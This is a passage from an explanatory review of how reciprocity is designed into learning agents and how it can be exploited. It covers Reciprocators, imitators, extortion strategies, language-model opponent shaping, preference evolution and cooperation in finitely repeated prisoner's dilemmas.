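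They regard the fading as partly useful. Once a partner's behaviour has settled, there is little need for a reward meant to change it, and the agent can go back to earning points. This makes sense if the designer wants reciprocity only as a means of influence. It is strange as a preference for returning good for good, because the agent is least grateful to its most dependable partners. Measuring kindness from a midpoint, as Rabin does, would avoid the problem, since a cooperator in the running game would count as equally kind however often it had cooperated before.

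A Reciprocator maximises its combined reward within a single episode, but the benefits of influencing a partner may come many episodes later. Zhou and colleagues compensate by setting the weight on the reciprocal reward by hand, and they acknowledge that a poor choice could sacrifice either influence or points. They would like later agents to adjust the weight themselves.

### Matching a partner's niceness

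Eccles and colleagues built their reward around imitation and kept no account of debts. They trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" are selfish learners. "Imitators" receive the game's payoff plus an intrinsic reward of

−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

where N measures how nice each agent has been recently. Older actions count for less, so an imitator eventually forgives.

Because the difference is squared, an imitator loses as much by being nicer than the innovator as by being less nice, so the reward discourages unreturned generosity as well as exploitation. If N were the number of recent acts of cooperation in the running game, an imitator that had cooperated three more times than the innovator would lose 9, and so would one that had cooperated three fewer times.

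Eccles and colleagues tried two ways of measuring niceness, one of which was a hand-made measure for each game. In Coins, a player's niceness falls when it takes the other player's coin. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, niceness rises when a player removes waste. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples, the measure is how many neighbours each eaten apple had.

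The other measure comes from a "niceness network", which estimates how much an innovator's action changes the imitator's expected return, again relative to what the innovator usually does. This is close to Zhou and colleagues' value influence. In Coins, the network learned to score taking the imitator's coin at −0.35 on average and other actions at about zero.

The imitator applies the same network to its own actions to measure how nice it has been. This works only if both players have the same options, view of the game and payoffs, so in Coins the researchers had to swap the colours that the innovator saw. The network is also unreliable for actions that innovators rarely take, so a further penalty discourages imitators from taking them. That penalty stabilised cooperation, but on its own it did no better than selfish training.

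Groups of one innovator and four imitators earned more in Cleanup and Harvest than groups of five selfish learners. In a typical game of Cleanup, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators joined it. The hand-made measure gave better results, but the learned one came close in Cleanup without requiring advance information about which actions were helpful.

Eccles and colleagues then took an innovator that had learned to cooperate and kept training several copies of it without imitators. The copies soon stopped contributing. The innovator had cooperated only because imitators copied it, so its reciprocity was strategic, whereas the imitators reciprocated because they were rewarded for doing so.

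The researchers trained another network to predict the players' actions in Cleanup and used it to estimate how strongly one player influenced another. With the hand-made measure, the innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97, and the imitators' influence on the innovator was 0.30. With the learned measure, these fell to 0.35 and 0.21, compared with 0.27 among selfish learners. The imitators evidently responded much less strongly with the learned measure, but still enough to change the innovator's behaviour.

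Eccles and colleagues think this kind of weakness explains why amTFT did better in Coins. Because amTFT switches between two policies, a partner can learn what triggers punishment more easily than it can with imitators, whose responses vary by degree. They suggest combining a learned measure of niceness with a sharp switch like amTFT's.

### Penalising betrayal

A much simpler reward requires no measurement and uses only the partner's last move. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave learners several rewards based on moral theories. Their "Deontological" agent loses 5 if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and gets 0 otherwise. The game's payoff is not part of its reward. Their prisoner's dilemma is the running example with 1 added to every payoff.

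Each pair of agents learned over 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The Deontological agent always ended up cooperating with a copy of itself. In all 100 runs against a selfish learner, it ended up cooperating while its opponent defected.

The reward covers only half of reciprocity, because after a partner defects, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. It therefore has no reason either to retaliate or to cooperate. The learning rule starts every move at a value of zero, and under this reward both replies to a defector stay tied at zero. The agent's generosity towards defectors probably comes from how the program breaks ties, and a different tie-breaking rule might have produced retaliation in some runs.

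Tennant and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward for cooperating in every round. Its results against the selfish learner were the same, so these experiments don't distinguish a norm of repaying cooperation from unconditional cooperation. The researchers left for later work a norm of punishing defectors by defecting against them.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) later used the same kind of penalty to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. The prompt described the payoffs and the last round's moves without naming the prisoner's dilemma, and labelled the moves "action1" and "action2". The model trained against either a tit-for-tat player or another learning model. One version received only the penalty, while another also received the game's payoff.

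The combined reward comes closer to reciprocity. With the running game's payoffs and a penalty of 5, an agent that defects on a partner that has just cooperated gains 1 in material payoff but loses 5 to the penalty, so its immediate reward falls by 4. If the partner has just defected, the penalty doesn't apply, and defecting raises the agent's immediate reward by 1. The agent therefore has a reason to repay cooperation and to avoid cooperating with defectors.

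Tennant and colleagues report that fine-tuning taught the models the intended moral strategies and could undo a selfish strategy learned earlier. Some strategies also carried over to other matrix games, but these resemble the training game, so they are a modest test of whether a model has acquired a general preference. It is also unclear how the models interpreted the goal, because they were prompted during training to choose the move that would earn the most points, while the moral reward might penalise that move.

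A designer can also turn a preference into examples instead of a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the best choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, calculated for a selfish utility function and for a moral one. Neither utility was a reciprocity preference, but a designer could prepare examples from Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's function in the same way, and the model would not have to discover the best choices through play.

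### When the players' incentives differ

In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues gave reinforcement learners a version of Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion that compares the agents' recent earnings. Like the original, this version resembles reciprocity only when inequality is a sign that somebody has defected.

Inequality may have other causes. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom must serve an extra five years for an earlier conviction, whatever either prisoner does. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the victim three. Comparing their sentences would make the victim look better off.

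Demir and colleagues tested the problem in a ten-player version of Harvest, in which half the players earned 1.5 per apple and half earned 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners lost so much reward for falling behind that they stopped moving. With a related method, which penalises an agent when the ratio between its reward and everyone else's departs from a target, low earners attacked high earners with a beam that removes a player for 25 steps. The attacks narrowed the gap even when the high earners had done nothing wrong.

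To fix this, Demir and colleagues place each agent's recent reward on a scale from the lowest to the highest it has had so far, and compare agents' positions on these scales. In the prison example, rescaling by the full range of sentences gives the defector a score of 1 and the victim 0. They also let designers hold more influential agents to a stricter standard, and had agents learn about others' rewards only from nearby agents. Agents with all three changes cooperated more than those with the original methods, and low earners no longer singled out high earners for attack.

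Rewards for reciprocating have the same problem, because a Reciprocator's balance subtracts a quantity in the partner's units from one in its own. If the partner's payoffs in the running game are twice as large and everything else is as in the three-round example, the agent's cooperation has an influence of 2 on the partner, while the partner's cooperation still has an influence of 1 on the agent. Each round of mutual cooperation therefore lowers the balance by 1. After the first such round, the agent gets a reciprocal reward of 2 for defecting and loses 2 for cooperating, even though its partner has only cooperated. Rescaling the influences would prevent this.

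Morri and colleagues' agent estimates its partner's payoffs from its own, so it avoids comparing the players' actual rewards. The estimate can be wrong in size and still be useful, as long as both players rank the outcomes the same way. In one test, mutual cooperation was worth 3 to the first player and 7 to the second, and being exploited was worth 0 to the first and −4 to the second. Two agents using the cooperative policy still reached the highest possible total. Neither agent was punishing defections in that test, so the result is evidence only about finding cooperation.

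### Reciprocity from other preferences

Reciprocity can also arise from training rewards that contain no term for reciprocating. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) varied how much agents shared rewards from one episode to the next. With two agents, they were on the same team in half of the episodes, and each agent's reward was a random mixture of its own payoff and the other's. In the other half, each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff. Agents saw only a noisy version of these relationships, and one might know much more about them than the other.

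In the running game, let w be the weight on the partner's payoff and 1 − w the weight on the agent's own. Cooperating changes the agent's immediate reward by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

so it is worthwhile if w is above one third. Suppose an agent knows nothing about its relationship with its partner except that they are on the same team with probability p. Teammates have an average w of one half, so the expected change is 3p/2 − 1. At the start p is one half and the agent expects to lose 0.25 by cooperating. If the partner cooperates, it is more likely to be a teammate, and once p rises above two thirds the agent expects to gain by cooperating too.

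The less informed agent therefore has a reason to follow the other's lead, even though neither agent's reward includes a term for repaying kindness. An agent's weight on its partner's payoff stays the same throughout the episode, however the partner behaves, but the agent's estimate of that weight changes.

Baker trained agents this way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.9 and twice the running game's stakes. In the tests, the agents' rewards were purely selfish, and the agents could observe this without noise. They still cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Agents trained only with selfish rewards always ended up defecting.

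Reciprocity emerged only with certain kinds of variation in training. It never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and agents knew their relationships exactly. Agents also needed to differ in what they knew and to play some training games against earlier versions of themselves. Otherwise they might never see enough different behaviour to learn that responding to it was useful.

Some agents also learned to judge partners by how they had treated others. Baker had three agents take turns playing in pairs while the third watched. In the test, an agent watched until the last round and then played a partner for the first time. It defected much more often if that partner always defected than if it always cooperated. Agents trained selfishly or without uncertainty never learned this. In a harder test, an agent had to distinguish a partner it had cooperated with from a known defector. The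 best-trained agents cooperated more with the former, by up to 60% in some runs, but their performance was far from perfect.

Baker's agents were trained with varied social preferences, which exposed them to partners whose behaviour was worth responding to. In the tests their reward was selfish, so their reciprocity looks like a strategy rather than a preference. A designer could use social preferences as a temporary aid to learning and still deploy an agent with a selfish objective.

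However, the agents may not have reciprocated only because it increased their own reward. Baker later found that in most of the games they generally did better when told that their relationships were uncertain, even though their rewards were selfish and their observations contained no noise. If they had only been working out how to earn the most reward, a false report of uncertainty should not have helped. The agents may have been treating each partner as a possible teammate, as they had learned to do in training.

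## How each kind of reciprocity is exploited

An agent may exploit others, be exploited by them, or both. An unconditional cooperator, for example, exploits nobody but is easy to exploit. In the running game, exploitation means earning more than 2 a round at the other player's expense.

Zhou and colleagues entered both kinds of reciprocator in one tournament, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which learners can calculate their payoffs exactly. The table shows what each row's agent earned per round against each column's agent, with 3 added to match the running game.

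| | Reciprocator | Naive learner | LOLA | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| **Naive learner** | 1.94 | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| **LOLA** | 1.92 | 1.70 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| **M-FOS** | 2.02 | 2.35 | 1.98 | 1.99 |

M-FOS exploited the naive learner, earning 2.35 to the learner's 1.12. A player's payoff in this game is 1, minus its own rate of cooperation, plus twice the other player's rate, so the naive learner must have cooperated in about 94% of rounds and M-FOS in about 53%. LOLA also earned more than the naive learner, 1.70 to 1.48, but less than the 2 that each player would earn if both always cooperated. Against the Reciprocator, M-FOS earned only slightly more, 2.02 to 1.94 (−0.98 to −1.06 in the paper's units). The Reciprocator and the naive learner did about equally well.

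The naive learner, LOLA and M-FOS all have selfish objectives, yet M-FOS exploited the naive learner and scored evenly with LOLA. So how an agent fares depends at least as much on whether it takes the other player's learning into account as on its objective.

The tournament is limited evidence for the Reciprocator because the Reciprocator's own designers ran it, and it covered only one small game and five algorithms. The fifth algorithm, M-MAML, is a selfish learner that starts from a specially trained policy, and M-FOS beat it by 2.19 to 1.44. M-FOS was a serious opponent, since it could learn from thousands of parallel training runs. But all favours in this game are the same size, which leaves an opponent little room to exploit the Reciprocator's reward. Zhou and colleagues did not run the full tournament in Coins, partly because training M-FOS against Reciprocators there would have taken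 too much computation.

### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who remembers only the last round can control how the two players' payoffs are related. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, either player can enforce a linear relationship between the two average payoffs, whatever the other does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies. Some of them are extortionate, which *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines as guaranteeing that a player's surplus exceeds the other's by a fixed percentage. The surplus is what a player earns above the payoff for mutual defection, so in the running game

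s₁ − 1 = χ · (s₂ − 1)

where s₁ and s₂ are the average payoffs of the extortioner and its partner, and χ is the extortion factor. With χ at 1 the strategy can be viewed as tit-for-tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out.

Suppose χ is 3. The extortioner can enforce this by cooperating with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and always defecting after its partner defects. It is a tit-for-tat player that fails to return two favours in seven. If the partner cooperates in a fraction x of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 5x/7 of them, and over a long game their average payoffs are

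- 1 − 5x/7 + 2x = 1 + 9x/7 for the extortioner
- 1 − x + 10x/7 = 1 + 3x/7 for the partner

The partner does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.43 and the extortioner 2.29. The partner can reduce the extortioner's score to 1 by always defecting, but then it also gets only 1.

A naive learner gives in to an extortioner because its payoff rises by 3/7 for each unit increase in x, and it changes its strategy in whatever direction raises its payoff. It treats the extortioner's strategy as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that holding out might lead the extortioner to offer better terms. In simulations reported in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021), every path of adaptation led to the same final state, even when the learner took large steps.

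The extortioner could return little more than half of its partner's cooperation and still leave the partner a reason to cooperate. It would then earn almost 2.5, and the partner barely more than 1. M-FOS came fairly close to this against the naive learner, with a surplus about 11 times the learner's. Meulemans and colleagues found that their learning-aware agents also learned policies similar to zero-determinant extortion when trained against naive learners. The match is not exact because these agents maximise their payoff over the naive learner's whole course of learning, including the period when it still has to be taught to cooperate.

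People can give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments that paired people with computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program did better than a generous one. More than half of the extortioners averaged a higher payoff than they would have from mutual cooperation.

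Extortion works poorly against a partner that won't adapt. A tit-for-tat partner answers each unreturned favour with a defection. The extortioner never cooperates after a defection, so both players eventually defect for good and average 1 point per round. An extortioner that can learn will do better by returning every favour. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) studies fixed "unbending" strategies that lead extortioners to fairness in this way, and *Outlearning extortioners* also proposes them to foster fairness and cooperation.

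Strategic reciprocity is safer once an agent's policy is fixed than while the agent is still learning. A fixed reciprocator can still lose a little to a defector, as amTFT's negative Safety scores showed, but the defector would have earned more by cooperating. If an agent is still adjusting to whatever its partner does, the partner can steer it into accepting a bad deal.

Two extortioners also hold each other to a surplus of zero, so an extortioner needs to stop extorting when its opponent does the same. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) found that the best strategies in a large collection exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones, which no strategy with a memory of one round can do. Similarly, M-FOS exploited the naive learner in the tournament but cooperated with LOLA and with another M-FOS agent.

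### Language models as shapers and victims

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could exploit another's learning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. The victim, a naive learner, saw the payoffs and the last round's moves, and updated its policy after every game of 20 rounds. The exploiting model, called the shaper, also saw a running count of outcomes over five successive games. It updated only after all five, to maximise its total payoff, so it could learn how its play affected the victim's later behaviour. Their method, ShapeLLM, is based on M-FOS.

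The shaper played three games in which it could gain at the other player's expense. The first was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The second was matching pennies, in which one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses a point if they differ. The third was chicken.

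Two other games tested whether shaping could help both players. In a stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer but yields less. The last game was the same prisoner's dilemma, except that the shaper got 6 for mutual cooperation. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
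|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with the shaper's extra reward | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

The victim's payoff of 0.10 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is lower than an extortioner would leave it. An extortioner has to leave its partner better off than constant defection would, which in this game limits the extortioner's own payoff to about 3.67. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the victim cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. By then the victim could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. It probably didn't learn this because it almost always cooperated and so had little experience of defecting. With more training, it might have learned to defect.

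Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested victims that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper finished with at least 3.95 in every case. The shaper's extra information doesn't explain this result, because when an ordinary learner received a count of the outcomes so far in each game, both players still ended up defecting.

In the last game, the same method led to cooperation because the shaper valued mutual cooperation more. The other player's payoffs hadn't changed, so it still faced a dilemma. The researchers also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this led to an equilibrium where the shaper cooperates and the other player defects. An altruistic shaper gains from cooperating even with a defector, but one with an extra reward for mutual cooperation has a reason to insist that the other player cooperate too.

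The models were very small, chose between fixed one-word moves, and couldn't talk to each other. The victims were also naive learners, so the study doesn't show how well a language model trained to reciprocate would resist exploitation.

### Cheap favours

A partner can exploit an agent's reciprocity preference through whatever the agent counts as a kindness or a harm. Agent P's bonus of 1.5, for example, depends only on whether P returns its partner's last move. Suppose the partner finds an action that counts as cooperation in the game but gives P only 0.1 and takes nothing from the partner. P still returns full cooperation, so P loses 1 and the partner gains 2. Since both players start with 1, the partner ends up with 3 and P with 0.1.

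A Reciprocator measures the size of each favour, which helps protect it from exploitation, but a large weight on the reciprocal reward can still make it return more than it received. Suppose the partner does it a favour with an influence of 0.2, and the Reciprocator's own cooperation and defection have influences of 1 and −1. With the weight of 5 that Zhou and colleagues used in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it gets a reciprocal reward of 1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. The difference of 2 is larger than the material reward of 1 it gives up by cooperating, so it returns a favour of 0.2 with one worth 2 to the partner. But its balance then falls to −0.8, so the partner can't simply exploit it the same way again.

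Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's utility function protects against this more thoroughly, provided that the agent's beliefs are correct. Suppose the partner can give the agent an amount g, and the agent can then spend 1 to give the partner 2. If the partner expects repayment with probability r, it means to leave the agent with 1 + g − r instead of 1, so its kindness is (g − r)/2. Repaying instead of refusing changes the agent's own kindness from −1 to 1. The agent is therefore indifferent when

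Y · (g − r) = 1

which gives r = g − 1/Y, as long as this is between 0 and 1. The agent repays less on average than it received, however much it cares about reciprocity. If it expected to repay more than the gift was worth, the gift would no longer be kind and it would have nothing to repay.

### Provocation

An opponent can also provoke a reciprocator into punishing it. In the game used as the running example, punishing doesn't lower the agent's payoff in the current round, because defecting is also the selfish choice. In other games, punishing often does lower the punisher's payoff.

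Suppose a partner's defection has left a Reciprocator with a balance of −2, and the agent can give up 3 of its own material reward to take 1 away from the partner. If the weight is 5, doing so earns it a reciprocal reward of 10. The balance rises to −1, so doing it again earns a reciprocal reward of 5, still more than the 3 it gives up. The agent has now given up 6 to take 2 away from the partner. A selfish agent would do this only if it expected to gain more than 6 later.

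Provoking the agent also hurts the provoker, so an ordinary selfish partner may have little reason to do it. A competitor that profits from the agent's losses does have a reason, and so does an opponent that can leave before the agent punishes it. The reward for punishing disappears once the balance reaches zero, but a new provocation restores it.

### Misjudged intentions and feuds

Considering a partner's intentions protects an agent from some of these tricks but exposes it to others. For example, if the agent excuses uncooperative behavior whenever the partner had no alternative, the partner has a reason to get rid of its alternatives beforehand.

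In the small ultimatum game from earlier, a player 2 with Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's utility and a reciprocity weight of 1 rejects the greedy split of 9 and 1, because player 1 could have proposed 5 each. If player 1 can remove the fair option beforehand without player 2 counting this as a choice, the greedy split no longer counts as unkind. Player 2 then accepts 1 rather than rejecting the offer and getting nothing, and player 1 gets 9 instead of 5. To prevent this, an agent has to judge why its partner has so few options.

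Honest mistakes can do lasting harm when both players are Reciprocators. If they agree about every influence, their balances are opposites. When one has a balance of −2, the other has a balance of 2 and a reward for repaying. But if both balances start at 0 and one agent wrongly records a harm of 2 while the other records nothing, their balances become −2 and 0. Any later move they agree about raises one balance by as much as it lowers the other, so the two still add up to −2. At least one agent will therefore always have a negative balance, which gives it a reward for doing harm.

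If such mistakes leave both balances at −1, each agent gets a reward for defecting. When both defect, their influences cancel and the balances stay at −1. The baselines eventually adjust and the reciprocal reward fades, but the game's own payoff still favours defection.

Strategic reciprocators can feud too, as two tit-for-tat players do after a single accidental defection. But a designer who cares only about payoff has a reason to add forgiveness, such as amTFT's threshold for ignoring small debits. An agent with a built-in preference for reciprocity values retaliation for its own sake, so it needs a separate rule for forgiveness, such as the fading memory of Eccles and colleagues' imitators.

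### Moving the baseline

A Reciprocator judges each move against a baseline of what its partner usually does, so a partner can change how its moves are judged by changing its habits. Any steady behaviour, however bad, eventually stops creating a debt. Suppose a partner cooperates in one round out of ten. Once the baseline has adjusted, each defection has an influence of −0.2 and each act of cooperation has an influence of 1.8. These add up to zero over ten rounds, as they would for a partner that cooperated in nine rounds out of ten.

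Zhou and colleagues train the baseline on a replay buffer, a store of past games. The buffer slows this manipulation but doesn't prevent it, because a patient opponent could still lower the baseline gradually.

The tournament provides little evidence about this defence, because it used exact calculations, while the paper describes the buffer as part of the experiments with sampled games. In the running game, a partner also gains little from making defection look normal, because the agent then gets no reciprocal reward for cooperating and tends to defect too. But the agent can no longer teach the partner to cooperate.

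### A selfish player facing a reciprocal one

In economic theory, agents that judge intentions correctly look harder to exploit. *Rotten Kids with Bad Intentions* (Netzer and Schmutzler, 2010) studies games between a selfish player and a reciprocal one, and proves that neither is ever kind in equilibrium. The selfish player gives no more than it has to, so the reciprocal player sees no good intentions to reward.

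Netzer and Schmutzler then look at games in which a selfish player moves first, for example by offering a wage, and a reciprocal player responds, for example by choosing how hard to work. The selfish player usually earns less than it would against another selfish player, and never earns more. If the responder is an altruist instead, the selfish player usually earns more than it would against a selfish responder, and never less. They conclude that a profit-maximising employer should look for altruistic workers and avoid reciprocal ones.

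In one of their examples, a project is worth 3 if it succeeds, and the worker's effort e is the probability of success. The employer pays a wage w only if the project succeeds. The employer's expected payoff is e(3 − w), and the worker's is ew − e². The table shows how the outcome changes with the weight the worker puts on reciprocity. Where there are several equilibrium wages, it uses the lowest.

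| Weight on reciprocity | Wage | Effort | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 2.63 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.63 |

The employer pays more because a reciprocal worker would respond to a low wage by working less, even though this would lower the worker's own payoff. The reciprocal worker therefore earns more than a selfish worker would, despite caring less about money. As the weight on reciprocity grows without limit, the wage approaches 3 and the worker gets everything.

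The result depends on the reference point. Netzer and Schmutzler require it to lie strictly between the least and the most that a player could efficiently have given. In other work they discuss, the worker compares the wage with what it could earn elsewhere, so any higher offer counts as kind and the employer profits from the worker's gratitude. A designer who sets the reference point this low makes the agent easy to exploit.

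The result also depends on Rabin's rule for leaving out wasteful choices. In the sequential version of the running game, that rule stops the second mover from returning a selfish partner's favour, so both players get 1. Under Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's rule, both can get 2, so the selfish player benefits from its partner's preference, and the partner benefits too. An agent that never returns favours done for selfish motives protects itself from exploitation but misses some exchanges that would benefit both sides.

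### Does a readiness to punish deter exploitation?

The wage example suggests that an agent known to punish at a loss may rarely have to, because others may treat it better. This is a possible answer to the objection that costly punishment makes an agent easy to provoke. Selfish agent S can't deter others this way in a last round, because everyone knows it would not punish at a loss.

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives a much more general version of this argument. It shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player because of how it changes others' behaviour. This undermines the assumption that an agent with a purely selfish objective will earn the most, though it doesn't mean that every game rewards a reciprocity preference or that a strong preference is better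 than a weak one.

Deterrence works only if the other player knows about the preference. An employer who mistakes a reciprocal worker for a selfish one will offer 1.50, and the worker will respond with less than the 0.75 effort that would maximise its own payoff. Both then lose money. A developer could publish an agent's reward function, but others would need a way to check that the agent has it.

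### Does selection remove the preference?

If reciprocators often lose to selfish agents, developers may stop using them. Economists study this kind of selection by assuming that preferences determine how agents play, while material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

How well reciprocators do depends heavily on whether agents can recognise each other's preferences. Suppose 10% of a population are reciprocators, the rest are selfish, and agents meet at random to play the running game once. If preferences are visible, reciprocators cooperate only with each other and average 1.1, while selfish agents get 1. If preferences are hidden and reciprocators cooperate with everyone, they average 0.2 and selfish agents average 1.2. Reciprocators can avoid that loss by defecting against strangers, but then they earn no more than selfish agents.

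Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, prove that when agents in a two-player game can observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient. This rules out stable mutual defection in the running game. If the agents can't observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which leaves mutual defection as the only stable outcome in the running game.

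In *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity* (1999 working paper; journal version 2001), Sethi and Somanathan consider agents that value the payoffs of sufficiently altruistic individuals and want to lower the payoffs of selfish ones. They show that such agents can invade a selfish population in a class of games where payoffs depend on everyone's combined actions. These reciprocators make the population less efficient when they are rare, because they deal mostly with selfish agents, but more efficient when they are common. Sethi and Somanathan argue that reciprocity therefore depends less on the details of selection than pure altruism or envy does.

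*Elimination of non-individualistic preferences in large population aggregative games* (2019) finds that selfish types earn more than others in large populations where everyone interacts with everyone else, whatever the initial mix of types. A likely reason is that a single agent's preference has almost no effect on how a large population behaves, so it can't deter anyone.

Recognizing other reciprocators may not be enough, even when it requires giving up little payoff. *Preferences and Cooperation* (Harris, 2018) studies agents that can give up some payoff to learn a partner's preferences. Reciprocators value mutual cooperation at more than its material payoff, so they are willing to give up too much to find each other.

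Suppose checking a partner lowers an agent's material payoff by 0.1, and finding a reciprocator raises it by 1. If reciprocators value mutual cooperation at 1.5 above its material payoff, finding another reciprocator raises their utility by 2.5. They will therefore start checking once they make up more than 4% of the population, but checking lowers their average material payoff until they reach 10%. Between these shares, they decline relative to selfish agents. Reducing the loss from checking lowers both thresholds in proportion, so the problem remains. Harris shows that when cooperation brings only modest gains or the preference is intense, reciprocators can't spread from a small initial share, however little checking reduces their payoff.

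Recognition can also help exploiters. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that zero-determinant strategies are not normally stable under selection and evolve into less coercive ones. But if players using these strategies can recognise each other, they can avoid the losses they would otherwise inflict on one another and keep exploiting everyone else.

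## What happens when the interaction is short

An interaction between two agents can be short in three ways. The game may have few rounds left. An agent may plan only a round or two ahead, even in a long game. Or its partner may be about to stop learning, so the agent has no further chance to influence what the partner learns. This can also happen in a long game, as when two trained agents play each other for a thousand rounds without updating their policies.

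### The threshold for strategic reciprocity

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, and after each round of the running game another follows with probability δ. An agent that always cooperates expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

and one that always defects expects

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2δ for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good if δ is at least 1/2. The agent could also defect once and then go back to cooperating, getting 3 and 0 in two rounds instead of 2 and 2. It would gain 1 now and lose 2 next round, so the threshold is again 1/2.

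When δ is 1/2, the expected number of further rounds is one. A round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 more than a round of mutual defection, which just makes up for the 1 the agent gives up now by cooperating.

No other strategy lowers the threshold in this game. Let S be the most cooperation that either player still has to give at any point in an equilibrium, counting a cooperative move now as 1 and discounting later ones by δ. A player that owes S can avoid giving it by stopping for good. At worst, the player then loses all of its partner's cooperation from the next round on. That cooperation amounts to at most δS and is worth 2 per unit, so the loss is at most 2δS. The player therefore keeps cooperating only if S is at most 2δS. If δ is below 1/2, S must be zero, so selfish players never cooperate.

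### When both players know the last round

Now suppose that both players are selfish and know that the game has ten rounds. In round ten, defecting can't hurt them later, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round nine can change this, they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round and to any game with a known number of rounds. A game with δ at 0.9 also lasts ten rounds on average, but backward induction doesn't apply because no round is certain to be the last.

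The result of backward induction depends on what the players know about each other. Against a program that always plays tit-for-tat, the selfish agent S does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, for a total of 21. Two S agents that reason backwards get only 10 each.

Whether agents cooperate also depends on what they know about the length of the game. The number of rounds is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this condition is enough to make cooperation possible.

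### A small chance of meeting a committed reciprocator

The best-known explanation of cooperation in games of known length depends on one player's slight doubt about the other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assume that player 2 is selfish and believes there is a small probability ε that player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. If player 1 is not restricted in this way, player 1 is selfish too.

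If player 1 ever departs from tit-for-tat, player 2 learns that it is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game. Until then, player 2 has a reason to try cooperating. It can cooperate until player 1 defects and then defect for good. With n rounds left, this earns it n more than mutual defection if player 1 is committed to tit-for-tat, and loses it at most 1 if player 1 is selfish. On average it gains at least

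εn − (1 − ε)

which is positive if n is large enough, however small ε is.

A selfish player 1 therefore has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. Defecting on a cooperator earns it at most 2 more than mutual defection, and only once, while imitation keeps player 2 cooperating. With the running game's payoffs, the proof shows that a selfish player 1 plays exactly like tit-for-tat as long as more than 8/ε + 2 rounds remain. If ε is 0.1, this threshold is 82 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds it reciprocates for more than 900.

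The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε but not on the length of the game. This limit is loose. Kreps and colleagues point out that, with payoffs close to these and a partner certain to play tit-for-tat, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although a selfish player would defect only in the last one. Cooperation may therefore survive in much shorter games than the formula suggests.

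Near the end, player 2 needs to be more confident that player 1 is committed to tit-for-tat. If player 2 cooperates in the second-to-last round, it gives up 1, and it gets 2 back only if player 1 is committed, because a selfish player 1 will defect in the last round anyway. Player 2 should therefore cooperate only if it thinks the chance that player 1 is committed is at least one half.

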